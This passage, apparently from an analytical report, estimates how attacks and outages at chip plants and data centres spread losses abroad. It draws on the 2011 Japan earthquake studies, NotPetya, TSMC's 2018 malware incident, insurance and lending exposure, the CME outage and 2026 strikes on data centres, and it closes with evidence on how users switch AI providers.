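Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of the same disaster within Japan. The losses they measured fell in the country that was hit, so they were not cross-border spillovers, but their data covered much more of the supply chain. They used a credit agency's records of who bought from whom, which included about half of all Japanese companies, and compared sales growth at companies with closer and more distant links to the disaster area.

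| Company's link to a company in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Customer | 3.8 |
| Customer's customer | 2.8 |
| Supplier | 3.1 |
| Supplier's supplier | 2.1 |

Suppliers lost sales because their customers had stopped buying. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, but Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced the country's economic growth the next year by 0.47 percentage points. In their model, trade between companies inside and outside the area more than doubled the reduction, which would otherwise have been 0.21 points.

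They also found that, over a year, Japanese companies could partly replace one material with another, while the Japanese-owned companies in America needed materials in nearly fixed proportions. The American study covered only the first months, when companies had little time to find alternatives, and many of the parts came from the companies' own factories in Japan. The American result is probably the better guide for AI chips, even for losses that last much longer than a few months, because a new chip supplier may need a year to get started.

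### NotPetya and the victims' customers

Malware can stop companies on several continents on the same day, whereas an earthquake damages one area. On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, which made computers' files unreadable. It first spread through accounting software that companies in Ukraine used for tax reports, and then from multinationals' Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks. Maersk, a Danish shipping company, had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Merck, an American drug maker, couldn't fill orders for some vaccines, and the attack cost it about $670 million.

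Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), in *Pirates without borders*, found that the victims' customers lost about four times as much as the victims. An earlier version of the paper describes eight large companies that the malware hit directly, with reported losses of $1.8 billion. The researchers compared 233 of these companies' customers around the world with companies of similar size in the same industry and country that did not buy from a victim. The customers' annual profits fell by 1.3% of their assets, or a quarter of a typical company's profits. In total, they lost an estimated $7.3 billion.

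That estimate is imprecise, with a statistical margin of error that runs from almost no fall in profits to a fall nearly twice as large. The total also includes losses to customers in the victims' own countries, so losses abroad were smaller than $7.3 billion.

The researchers also found that customers with five or more suppliers in the victim's industry had no fall in profits, and that the losses were concentrated among those with fewer. A company that buys HBM has only three large suppliers to choose from worldwide, and for the most advanced AI processors it has, in practice, one foundry.

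Unlike the earthquake, NotPetya had no measurable effect on the victims' suppliers or their customers' customers, probably in part because it ended sooner. Many victims stopped work for three or four weeks, and their customers spent cash reserves and borrowed from banks, which let them keep their staff and continue investing. A long halt at a chip plant could exhaust those reserves. The victims' losses outlasted the outage because affected customers were more likely to find new suppliers and drop the old ones.

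### Three days of malware at TSMC

On the evening of 3 August 2018, malware that was not aimed at TSMC began spreading through the company's plants in Taiwan. Liberty Times Net reported that staff had connected a new machine to the network without checking it for viruses, and that the machine carried a variant of WannaCry, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The malware reached machines at several plants through TSMC's private network. The most advanced plants, which made 7-nanometre chips, took the longest to recover.

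By the afternoon of 5 August, about 80% of the affected machines were working again, and TSMC expected the rest to follow the next day. TSMC (2018) estimated that day that the incident would reduce its revenue for the quarter by 3%. Its third-quarter results later put the reduction at about 2%, or some $170 million, and reported that the company had made up about 75% of the affected shipments before the quarter ended. Its annual report records a loss of NT$2.6 billion, about $85 million.

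This is the closest real example of one event stopping several advanced chip plants at once, and it seems to have done little harm to customers abroad. Chips arrived late, but most by only weeks. The machines were intact, and engineers only needed to clean and restart them.

The same three days would cost more now. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, so 2% of that would be more than $900 million. Catching up would also be harder, because a plant that already runs at full capacity can't easily make extra chips the following month.

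Faulty supplies can also stop production. In January 2019 TSMC found that a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used to print circuits, had contaminated wafers at one of its plants. Someone who tampered with a supplier's product could therefore cause losses at a chip plant without entering it, and those losses could spread to the plant's customers in other countries.

### One plant or all of Taiwan

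The best-known estimates of the losses from a halt in Taiwanese chip production are for events much larger than an attack on one plant. In 2021 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, estimated that a one-year halt at every foundry in Taiwan would cost electronics makers around the world $490 billion in sales. In 2023 Avril Haines, then US director of national intelligence, told senators that stopping TSMC's production would cost the world between $600 billion and $1 trillion a year for the first several years.

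In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of the world's annual output, and that a blockade would cost about 5%. Chips account for a large part of these losses, but the estimates also include the collapse of trade with China, sanctions and turmoil in financial markets. In a war, other plants in Taiwan could not take over a damaged plant's work, and ships might not be able to collect finished chips.

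If an attack closed a plant with 5% of TSMC's sales for a year, the company would lose about $9 billion at its current rate of sales. The 2021 estimate put Taiwanese foundries' chip sales at roughly $40 billion a year, so each lost dollar of chips would cost electronics makers about $12 in sales. That ratio gives a rough estimate of $110 billion in lost sales for electronics makers, or about 1% of Bloomberg's figure for a war.

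Even $110 billion is probably too high for one plant, because it leaves out existing chip stocks and extra production at other plants. The ratio is also uncertain. TSMC's sales have more than doubled since 2023, and much of the growth has come from expensive AI chips, while the 2021 estimate mostly covered chips for phones, computers and cars.

TSMC would also decide which customers went without chips. Its 3-nanometre lines make chips for phones as well as AI. If AI companies offered more money for the remaining capacity, or governments pressed TSMC to supply them first, the attack might barely slow AI development while phone makers in China, India and Vietnam had to cut production.

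### Chips already at work

AI chips already in data centres keep working while a chip plant is closed. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power and adds eight more each month. An attack closes a plant that makes a quarter of the new chips, and once stocks run out, the supply of those chips stops for six months. After those six months, the world has 136 units instead of 148, which is 8% less, but still 36% more than when the shortage began.

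The loss falls mainly on people who were waiting for new computing power. If sellers serve their largest customers first, as they often do in a shortage, a government or company building its first AI data centre could receive nothing for half a year, while a large American cloud company with the same delivery dates gets most of its order. Someone using a chatbot in Brazil might notice only that limits on free use lasted longer than expected.

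## How do financial markets and insurers spread the loss?

When a chip plant closes, most of the people harmed are those waiting for chips, but financial losses can also reach people who have no use for the damaged facility. A retired teacher in Canada, for example, may own shares in the company that runs a data centre in the Gulf, and her pension fund may have lent money to build it. Exchanges and banks also run on data centres, so losing one can stop trading in other countries.

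### Share prices

In late June 2026, AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from about a quarter in 2022, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The index accounts for around half the value of all the world's shares, so American AI companies made up about a quarter of the world total, before counting TSMC, Samsung and others listed in Asia. A worldwide index fund buys shares in proportion to their value, so anyone who saves through one has at least about a quarter of that money in AI companies.

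The share depends on which companies count as AI companies. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* cites a JP Morgan list of 30 companies that AI strongly affects, including some in property and utilities. Together, the 30 companies made up 44% of the S&P 500 in October 2025. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) reported in late November that stock prices fell sharply in the autumn over doubts about AI companies' prospects, so the share may have slipped since June. New listings increase it. SpaceX sold stock to the public this year in the largest such sale ever, and investors expect OpenAI and Anthropic to follow.

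A strike on one building should hardly affect a broad fund. A Dutch pension fund with $10 billion in world shares might have 3% of that in a company that loses a data centre. If the company's shares fall by 2%, the fund loses $6 million, or 0.06%. But if investors decide that all data centres are riskier and mark down every AI company by 10%, the fund loses about $250 million.

Much of a loss like this only moves wealth from one investor to another. If a frightened investor sells for $90 a share that was worth $100 the day before, and the price then recovers, the buyer gains the $10 that the seller lost. Share prices fell around the world when the Gulf war began at the end of February, but the Bank of England says the drop "quickly reversed". By late June the S&P 500 was around 10% above its December level. The same loss is also easy to count twice. If a company has to spend $3 billion on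 repairs and its market value falls by $3 billion as a result, the total loss is still $3 billion.

Price falls do more lasting harm when investors have borrowed to buy shares. Some funds promise twice the daily return of an index, so they hold $200 of shares for every $100 their investors put in. If shares fall by 10%, the fund has $180 of shares but only $80 of its investors' money left. To restore the two-to-one ratio, it has to sell $20 of shares that day, which pushes prices down further. American funds like these hold only about $200 billion, compared with $15 trillion in ordinary share funds. Hedge funds are a bigger concern because their borrowing from brokers to buy shares has grown by around 40% in a year.

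The Bank of England modelled a much larger shock, in which American shares fall by 45% over six quarters and companies everywhere pay more to borrow. British output ends up 2.2 percentage points lower. Higher borrowing costs account for about half of that drop and lower share prices for about 36%. The scenario starts with investors losing faith in AI profits, and a single drone strike would be very unlikely to cause a shock this severe.

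### Loans for data centres

Lenders are taking on more of the risk because AI companies can no longer pay for all their construction from their own income. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry forecasts of more than $5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending over five years, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. About half would come from outside the AI companies, mostly as debt. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

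Bonds are loans that investors can trade, and pension funds and insurers in many countries buy them. Private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies without a public market, is harder to see. The OECD estimated that AI investment's share of this lending rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

Lenders' losses from a strike depend on who borrowed. Amazon repays its bonds from the whole company's income, so losing one or two sites barely affects its bondholders. But developers increasingly set up a separate company to own a single data centre and borrow against the rent it will earn. If an attack destroys the data centre and the tenant stops paying, that company may have no other income to repay lenders.

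A data centre's investors lose money in a fixed order. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. The owners put in $2 billion, junior lenders put in $3 billion at a high interest rate, and senior lenders, who have the first claim on whatever is left, put in $5 billion. An attack does $6 billion of damage, and nobody rebuilds.

| Insurance pays | Owners lose | Junior lenders lose | Senior lenders lose |
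| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $6 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $3 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | 0 |
| Nothing | $2 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |

Any of these investors can be abroad, and some may not know what they own. The Bank of England says that it becomes harder to identify who bears the risk as borrowing arrangements become more complicated. For example, a fund in Japan might hold a small share of a bundle of loans that includes one for a building in a war zone.

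### What insurance covers

One large site can be worth more than any single insurer could afford to pay out. *Boom in Hyperscale Data Centers Puts Re/Insurers to the Test* (Delpuech, 2026) gives an estimate by the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings that a single campus can be worth $20 billion to $30 billion. Insurance for a big bridge or tunnel is usually limited to $5 billion to $10 billion. Several insurers therefore share the risk of insuring a campus and pass part of it to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. These companies can be in different countries, so a fire at a campus in Texas can lead to payments from London, Zurich and Munich.

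*Global data centre insurance market projected to exceed $24bn by 2030* (Willard, 2026) puts the whole market for data centre insurance at about $11 billion a year. If an attack destroyed a fully insured $30 billion campus, the claim would use up nearly three years of that income. Insurers often don't provide full cover, though, and as much as half the value of a very large campus may be uninsured, according to *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026).

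Delpuech expects owners to keep much of the risk to computing equipment themselves, which could leave the owners of AI sites with large losses. Jabbour cites an average American building cost of $11.7 million a megawatt, or about $12 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre. The first one-gigawatt phase of the large AI campus in the United Arab Emirates costs $30 billion. Most of the difference is presumably chips and other equipment, so an owner who insured only the building would bear more than half of a total loss.

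The insurer Zurich thinks the industry may soon have to sell some of this risk to investors, according to Claims Journal's *Zurich Sees Data Center Boom Spurring Insurance Securitization* (2026). Insurers usually do this through catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high interest rate, but investors lose some or all of the money they put in if a specified disaster happens. Selling the risk would bring in more money to pay claims and spread the losses over more countries.

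#### Claims from users abroad

Insurance for lost business usually pays only if the policyholder's premises are physically damaged. Most people who lose service have no damaged property, so they often cannot claim, although some policies also cover damage at a supplier. Cover normally starts after a waiting period of several hours, so insurers pay nothing for a short outage.

| Who might claim | Loss | Likely obstacle |
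| --- | --- | --- |
| The data centre's owner | Building and machines | War exclusion |
| A shop abroad that used its services | Sales | The shop itself is undamaged |
| A factory abroad waiting for chips | Production | The policy may not cover damage at suppliers |
| A company whose data an intruder copied | Investigation, lawsuits | The policy may exclude attacks by states |

*The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* (Wood, 2026) reports that outages rarely trigger insurance policies that depend on damage. Three financial regulators have each responded to this problem differently, and none has settled who pays for a data centre outage.

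Customers may get some compensation from the provider instead. Amazon waived all charges in its Middle East cloud region for March 2026, according to Developments Today's *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom*. But under such a waiver, a shop that pays $1,000 a month for hosting and loses $50,000 in sales would recover only the $1,000.

#### War exclusions

Ordinary property policies usually exclude war. Insurers can cover fires because only a few of their customers have one in any year, and the other customers' premiums pay for the damage. A war can damage hundreds of insured buildings in a week, and past claims give little idea of when the next war will start.

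The war exclusion is fairly easy to apply to a drone strike in a declared conflict. It is much harder to apply to a breach, because someone first has to show that a state was behind it. Merck's property insurers refused to pay for NotPetya damage, arguing that the malware was a warlike act by Russia. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck, finding that the exclusion applied only to military action. Since that year Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required its members' cyber policies to exclude at least the most damaging attacks by states. A company with such a policy could wait months to learn whether it is covered while governments work out who attacked it.

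Owners can buy separate war cover, but it becomes expensive when they most need it. The clearest price data from after the Gulf war began are for ships. Cover for most oil tankers in the region had cost around 0.25% of the ship's value, according to Semafor's *Insurance rates for tankers passing through Hormuz could double* (2026), and by 3 March many insurers were cancelling policies to renegotiate them. Three days later, Insurance Journal's *Maritime Insurance Premiums Surge as Iran Conflict Widens* (2026) reported increases of more than 1000% in some cases. A 1000% increase on the earlier rate would raise the price of covering a $100 million tanker from $250,000 to $2.75 million.

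A shipowner can keep a tanker out of the Gulf until insurance prices fall, but the owner of a data centre there has to pay or go uninsured. The Council on Foreign Relations noted in October that insuring Gulf data centres was becoming more expensive. Developers elsewhere also face cautious insurers, so war is only one reason for the caution. *Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell, 2026) lists sceptical insurers among developers' problems, along with hardware shortages, angry neighbours and slow permits.

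### A trading halt caused by one data centre

On the evening of 27 November 2025, CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, stopped trading for more than ten hours because a data centre near Chicago had overheated. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil or a government bond. The overheating was an accident and had no connection to AI, but it shows how quickly a failure at one site can affect markets elsewhere.

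Staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, the site's owner, CyrusOne, said in a statement reported in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The cooling system overloaded, and the temperature inside passed 38°C. Carrier Management (2025) adds that the site was about twenty years old and that some critical functions weren't automated. At 4:19 that morning, Chicago time, CyrusOne first told CME and other clients about problems, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME announced the halt at 8:41 that evening.

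Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) report in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* that trading in gold, oil, American interest rates and share indices stopped from Tokyo to London. Palm oil trading in Malaysia also had problems. Thomas Texier of the London brokerage Marex told them that there are few other places to trade the main products. CME's customers had traded more than 26 million contracts a day in October, but the stoppage came on the day after Thanksgiving, which is usually quiet in the United States, and this probably limited the harm.

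Companies use these contracts to protect themselves against price changes. An airline in Singapore, for example, might hold contracts for a million barrels of oil and want to sell them that morning. If the price falls by $2 a barrel before trading resumes, the airline loses $2 million and whoever is on the other side of the contracts gains $2 million. The gain and loss cancel out, but both sides took a risk they may have wanted to avoid. Investors who found another way to trade also paid more. One fund manager in Britain who traded American government bonds directly found fewer traders and a bigger gap between buying and selling prices.

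CME had a backup site near New York but didn't switch to it, because the information it had suggested that the outage would be short. After a missile strike, nobody would expect a quick repair, so an exchange might well switch to its backup. Insurance Journal (2025) explains that exchanges prefer to match all their orders in one place, and that trading firms put their computers next to that site to save fractions of a second. Many of those firms would still have slower connections to a backup site, or none.

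#### What central banks have said

CME's problem was its dependence on one supplier, a risk central banks also worry about. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warns that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" adds to the operational risks of companies and public authorities. The Bank of England said in July that firms and regulators should reassess whether their main technology suppliers could withstand and recover from attacks. It also wants Britain to implement its rules for critical third parties, which let financial regulators supervise suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank's November report warned against relying too heavily on a single cloud provider, according to CFi.CN's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026), a short Chinese summary.

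The Bank of England also describes how trouble at one AI company can spread to others. Five large technology companies provide much of the income of chip makers and data centre builders. Some technology companies also invest in AI developers, which then spend the money on the investors' products. If a strike made one of the five cut its spending, sales and share prices would fall at its suppliers, including companies in Taiwan and South Korea that had lost nothing in the attack.

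These are warnings about what could happen, and the banks' main concerns are cyberattacks, debt and high share prices, so they are little help in estimating the cost of a strike on one data centre. A bank can spread its work over two cloud companies and still be vulnerable if both rent space in the same building. A list of CME's cloud suppliers would not have revealed its dependence on CyrusOne, which was its landlord.

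### Separating the strikes from the war

The fall and recovery of share prices in March say almost nothing about data centres, because much larger things were happening. Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, and oil was on its way to around $100 a barrel. To isolate the effect of one piece of news, economists use an event study. They first measure how a company's shares usually move with the market, perhaps over the previous 120 trading days. They then compare the actual change on the day of the news with the change they would have expected:

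abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here b measures how strongly the shares follow the market, and a is their average daily change when the market is flat. If a is 0, b is 1.2 and the market falls by 2%, the expected change is −2.4%. If the shares fall by 3%, the abnormal return is −0.6%.

The timing makes it difficult to separate the strikes' effect on Amazon's share price from the war's. The war began on a Saturday and the first drones hit on the Sunday, so American investors reacted to both on Monday 2 March. Subtracting the market's average movement doesn't solve this, because a war affects companies differently. Expensive oil, for example, hurts an airline more than a software company. A better test would compare Amazon with cloud companies that had no damaged sites on Tuesday 3 March, the first trading day after Amazon confirmed the strikes.

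Even then, the effect might be too small to detect. If the strikes caused a $3 billion loss at a company worth $2 trillion, its shares should fall by 0.15%, while large technology shares often move by more than 1% in a day for no obvious reason. In *Iran's revenge*, Chan (2026) described the disruption as localised and limited, which also suggests a small effect. Amazon could therefore have lost money even if a study found no abnormal fall in its shares.

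The October strikes on Yandex would be easier to study. Russia and Ukraine had been at war for more than four years, so investors had already allowed for the war, and the strikes disabled a large part of the company's capacity. But Russian investors bought Yandex's Russian business from its Dutch parent company in 2024, so most of any loss from a fall in its shares would probably stay in Russia.

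### Investment in the Gulf after the strikes

Decisions about new data centres show investors' fears more directly than share prices do. Pure Data Centre Group, a London developer, paused all its investment in the Middle East after an Iranian missile or drone damaged one of its facilities, according to Developments Today. Its chief executive, Gary Wojtaszek, said nobody would commit large amounts of new money until things settled down.

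The biggest change of plan is at the AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where the partners had intended to build five gigawatts of capacity on a single 26-square-kilometre site. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the project will now probably become a network of data centres across the Emirates. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first gigawatt should go ahead where planned, with extra protection, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start operating this year.

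Reuters relied on unnamed sources and could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or the schedule. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going as planned but that the details were under continuous review. Spreading out, as Yandex is doing, would also take more land, power connections and air defence.

The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* argues that Iran wanted to make investors nervous and failed. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar still plan eight to ten gigawatts of AI computing between them. Pure's pause suggests that the attacks partly worked, at least for a time. Both can be true, because a developer that has already spent billions on a site has a strong reason to finish it, while one that hasn't started can wait. The threat continues, since Iran's security chief said in mid-October that data centres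 and their undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed.

Other countries gain some of what the Gulf loses. In March, investors expected Europe to benefit as companies spread their data over more places, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). An equipment maker in Germany might lose an order from Abu Dhabi and win one from Spain. A delay costs businesses more if they had counted on the Gulf's computing power and can't find it elsewhere at the same price.

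The strikes could also reduce the money available for data centres in other regions. The Emirates agreed to invest in US data centres for Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, in return for access to American chips. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* calls Gulf investors a crucial source of funding for the industry. If air defence, repairs and lost oil sales left them with less to invest, American developers would have to borrow more or build less.

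## How large can the loss abroad be, and what keeps it small?

The cost of an outage abroad varies greatly between countries, mainly because some have a substitute ready and others do not. To estimate one country's loss, multiply three numbers:

loss = daily value of the activity × share that depends on the facility × effective days without a substitute

Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, each do $200 million of online business a day, and 10% of it runs through a data centre in a third country. When an attack stops the data centre, each country starts losing $20 million a day.

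In Northland, service returns at a steady rate over ten days. On average, half of it is missing during that time, so the outage amounts to five effective days and causes a loss of $100 million. Southland's companies have a tested backup, and their service returns at a steady rate over six hours. Their outage amounts to an eighth of an effective day and causes a loss of $2.5 million. Northland loses 40 times as much as Southland, although the two countries depended equally on the data centre.

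Real recoveries are less smooth. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, divide an outage into stages. At first the user loses everything that depended on the cloud. Then a backup starts and covers part of the activity. After the cloud service returns, the user still needs time to restore data and restart programs, and the remaining loss shrinks steadily to zero. In their model:

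effective days = U + b × (T − U) + b × V ÷ 2

Here T is the length of the outage, U is the time until the backup starts, b is the fraction of the loss that remains while the backup runs, and V is the recovery time afterwards. If no backup starts before the service returns, the result is T + V ÷ 2. For a six-day outage with four days of recovery and a backup that covers 70% of the activity, Northland's loss would be:

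| Backup | Effective days | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | $160 million |
| Starts after four days | 5.2 | $104 million |
| Starts after one day | 3.1 | $62 million |

The share that depends on the facility is the hardest number to find. Lloyd's of London used a rough rule that a day's interruption costs a company 1/365 of its annual sales, and suggested counting only online sales. Lopez and Nkameni reject the restriction to online sales, because a company that sells nothing online can still stop working when its staff lose access to a program. But the rule can also overstate the loss, because some sales are only delayed. Someone who can't order a fridge on Sunday may order it on Monday, though a taxi driver who can't take passengers on Sunday loses those fares.

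### Losses the formula misses

The formula covers only direct users' losses. If a parts maker in Northland can't take orders, its customers lose money too. The customers of NotPetya's victims lost about four times as much as the victims did. At that ratio, Northland's direct loss of $100 million would lead to another $400 million in losses among customers. But the ratio comes from a single event and has a wide margin of error.

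For theft, the formula gives zero, because copying a model or a database causes no days without service.

The formula also assumes that every day costs the same. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) simulated a breach at an AI supplier serving many invented banks, and the worst losses rose faster and faster the longer the supplier took to fix the problem.

Finally, several sites may fail together. According to Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres but was unprepared for three strikes in four days. Adding up the losses from three separate failures can greatly underestimate the total, because each site that fails can no longer stand in for the others.

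*Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner, 2026) simulates the failure of companies in Ecuador, one at a time and in groups, using supply links inferred from 2015 tax records. In the network around the shellfish industry, the failure of one cargo-handling company cut total output by 6.5%, and the failure of a smaller one cut it by 0.2%. When both failed, output fell by 35%, more than five times the sum of the two separate losses, because customers could no longer find enough other handlers.

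Such pairs were rare. Of two million random pairs, only 0.14% did more than four times the damage of the two separate failures. On average across all pairs, failing together added less than 1% to the damage. Adding up the damage from each failure therefore works well for unrelated accidents, but it is less safe in a war, when an attacker may go after several sites that do the same job. The simulation's results don't apply directly to data centres, but cloud companies' sites are substitutes for each other in much the same way.

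### How many attacks have harmed people abroad?

Most of the losses reported abroad so far have been small or short. Amazon said most of its Gulf customers had resumed work in other regions, and taxi booking in Kazakhstan came back within a day. Even data centre operators usually lose modest amounts in ordinary outages. In an Uptime Institute survey cited by Jabbour, most operators put the cost of their latest significant outage above $100,000, but only about one in five put it above $1 million.

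Connor Martin wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in October that the Yandex strikes would have "minimal effect" on the global race to develop and adopt AI. His main reason is that Russia is far from the leading edge, as much as three to five years behind the United States and China by one estimate. This is convincing for Russia, but it wouldn't apply to an attack on a leading American developer. His assessment also concerns progress in AI and doesn't cover the loss of everyday services abroad, such as taxis in Almaty.

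There have now been enough attacks to ask how often they cause losses abroad. NBC News counted at least 27 attacks on data centres by 17 October 2026. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), calls that figure conservative and says more attacks have happened since. On 18 October, for example, Ukraine hit a site serving the Russian social network VKontakte. The world has more than 12,000 data centres, so attackers have hit only a tiny fraction of them.

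How many of the 27 harmed people in other countries depends on what counts as harm:

- If only widespread service failures abroad count, there is one clear case, the third Yandex strike.
- If all three Yandex strikes count as one campaign with a shared result, there are three, or 11%.
- If foreign owners' losses count too, the three Amazon sites hit in March and the damaged Gulf site of London's Pure Data Centre Group bring the total to seven, or 26%.

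Even these percentages are approximate, since a night on which drones hit two sites could count as one attack or two.

Many of the other attacks probably had little effect abroad, because the sites served people nearby. Russian drones damaged data centres in Kyiv on 23 September, and about 100,000 households in and around the city had internet problems. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* that one provider restored service to most customers within about two hours. All the disruption she describes was inside Ukraine. According to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, an attack in March hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data. People abroad would have had little reason to use the data centres in either city.

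But a lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody abroad lost anything. Journalists are much less likely to hear about a small Pakistani software company losing its database in the Emirates than about a taxi app failing in a capital city, and the company has good reasons not to tell its customers. A business may not even know which data centre its supplier used.

Reporters also miss attacks, especially minor ones. Suppose the list of 27 leaves out 20 minor attacks that had no effect abroad, and that nine of the listed attacks harmed foreign users but the harm abroad was reported for only three. The apparent share of attacks that harmed foreign users would be 3 out of 27, or 11%, while the true share would be 9 out of 47, or 19%. If only four attacks had harmed foreign users, the true share would be 9%, and the published cases would slightly overstate the danger. The bias can therefore go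 in either direction, although unreported harm abroad seems to be the bigger problem.

The count also covers only attacks in armed conflicts. A poisoned software package can reach users in dozens of countries within hours, so a similar count of breaches would probably show losses abroad much more often.

### Changing AI provider

How quickly a user abroad can switch depends partly on which services they already use. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed people who use AI chat assistants. The 170 active users who gave full answers used an average of 2.83 services, and only 17.6% used one. If a chatbot went down, most of these people could open another within a minute. But the survey was small and covered only individuals.

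Companies also buy from several developers but rarely replace one with another. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of teams changed AI provider in a year, while the share of large companies using three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%. JPMorgan built its internal AI system, which serves over 200,000 employees, so it could switch between outside models. Goldman Sachs's assistant can use models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and the bank says this reduces the risk of depending on one supplier.

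Those figures are only partly reassuring, because a company can use several models without having tested whether one could replace another. It might use one to write code, another to search documents and a third to answer customers. That company would count among the 81%, but an outage of one model could still stop one of those three jobs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that users also leave their conversation history and personal settings behind when they switch.

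The same paper has evidence that users can switch models in large numbers if they have time. The evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. Between May and September 2025, closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, handled about 80% of the text on OpenRouter. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers handled only 23%, though their total use was still growing. The two figures cover slightly different groups, but that difference can't explain such a large drop.

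A move towards open models could reduce losses abroad, because anyone with suitable chips can run them in any country. But OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, and its customers are not typical. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that more than half the use of open models there was for role-play and storytelling, and people using models for those purposes can switch more casually than a bank can.

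This evidence gives little information about public services. The Associated Press reports that Russian arbitration courts had to cancel or postpone hearings after the October strikes, but they had lost access to databases, an ordinary cloud service, rather than to an AI model. No one seems to have published a count of how many hospitals, courts or ministries rely on a single AI developer, but a hospital would probably find it harder than a student to change models in an afternoon.

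#### Four weeks without ChatGPT

In 2023, the whole of Italy suddenly lost an AI service. Its data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT at the end of March, and the service stayed blocked for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) studied Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Their output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the ban, then returned to normal.

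A later study of the same ban, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that less experienced programmers produced more and better work while they briefly had no ChatGPT. Across all Italian users, it found no significant change in the amount or quality of output, but *Beyond Code* (2025) notes that they closed fewer issues (reported faults and requests for improvements).

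These results support the view that people adapt quickly, but they are old, and the ban was easier to adapt to than an attack would be. ChatGPT was only four months old, so hardly anyone had rebuilt their work around it. Italians could also get round the ban with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country but wouldn't help if an attack had destroyed the machines.

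### When everyone switches at once

The evidence on switching mostly covers customers who move one at a time, but a large attack would send many customers to the same few competitors at once.

Suppose three companies handle 40, 30 and 30 units of AI work a day, and each could handle 10% more. If one customer leaves the largest company, the other two can easily take on that customer's work. But if an attack stops all of the largest company's machines, the other two can take on only six of its 40 units. The remaining 34 units (85%) have to wait, even if every customer already has an account with a competitor.

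Spare AI chips are scarce. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, told Associated Press that the worldwide shortage of high-end chips and the sanctions on Russia would make Yandex's repairs long and costly. He doubted that a full repair was possible even in a year. He spoke before Yandex said that its supercomputers had survived, so he may have overestimated the damage, but the shortage affects anyone who has to replace AI chips.

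Two AI developers may also rent machines in the same data centre, just as two cloud companies may share a building, so a reserve model can fail along with the main one. Backups can be lost in the same way. Lopez and Nkameni recall that a fire in 2021 destroyed a data centre belonging to the French cloud company OVHcloud, and some customers lost their backups because they were stored there.

Many organisations that run important services on Amazon's cloud also use Amazon for backups, monitoring or logins, according to *Cloud tech outages*, from the French business school IÉSEG. Moving to another Amazon region doesn't completely remove the dependence. Roy Illsley, an analyst quoted in Computing's *AWS outage exposes critical cloud vulnerabilities and raises sovereignty concerns*, says all of Amazon's regions share a control plane in Virginia, except those for the American government and a separate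 European service.

Data residency rules can also delay a move. Jabbour cites a Reuters report that an insurance platform in the Emirates needed its regulator's approval before temporarily moving its work abroad after the March strikes.

Reliance on AI is also growing. Jabbour argues that once payments, deliveries and hospitals depend on AI at every step, a loss of computing power will resemble a power cut. He cites a McKinsey forecast that inference will account for more than half of all AI computing by 2030. One reason for the growth is that falling prices let companies afford to use AI for routine work. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

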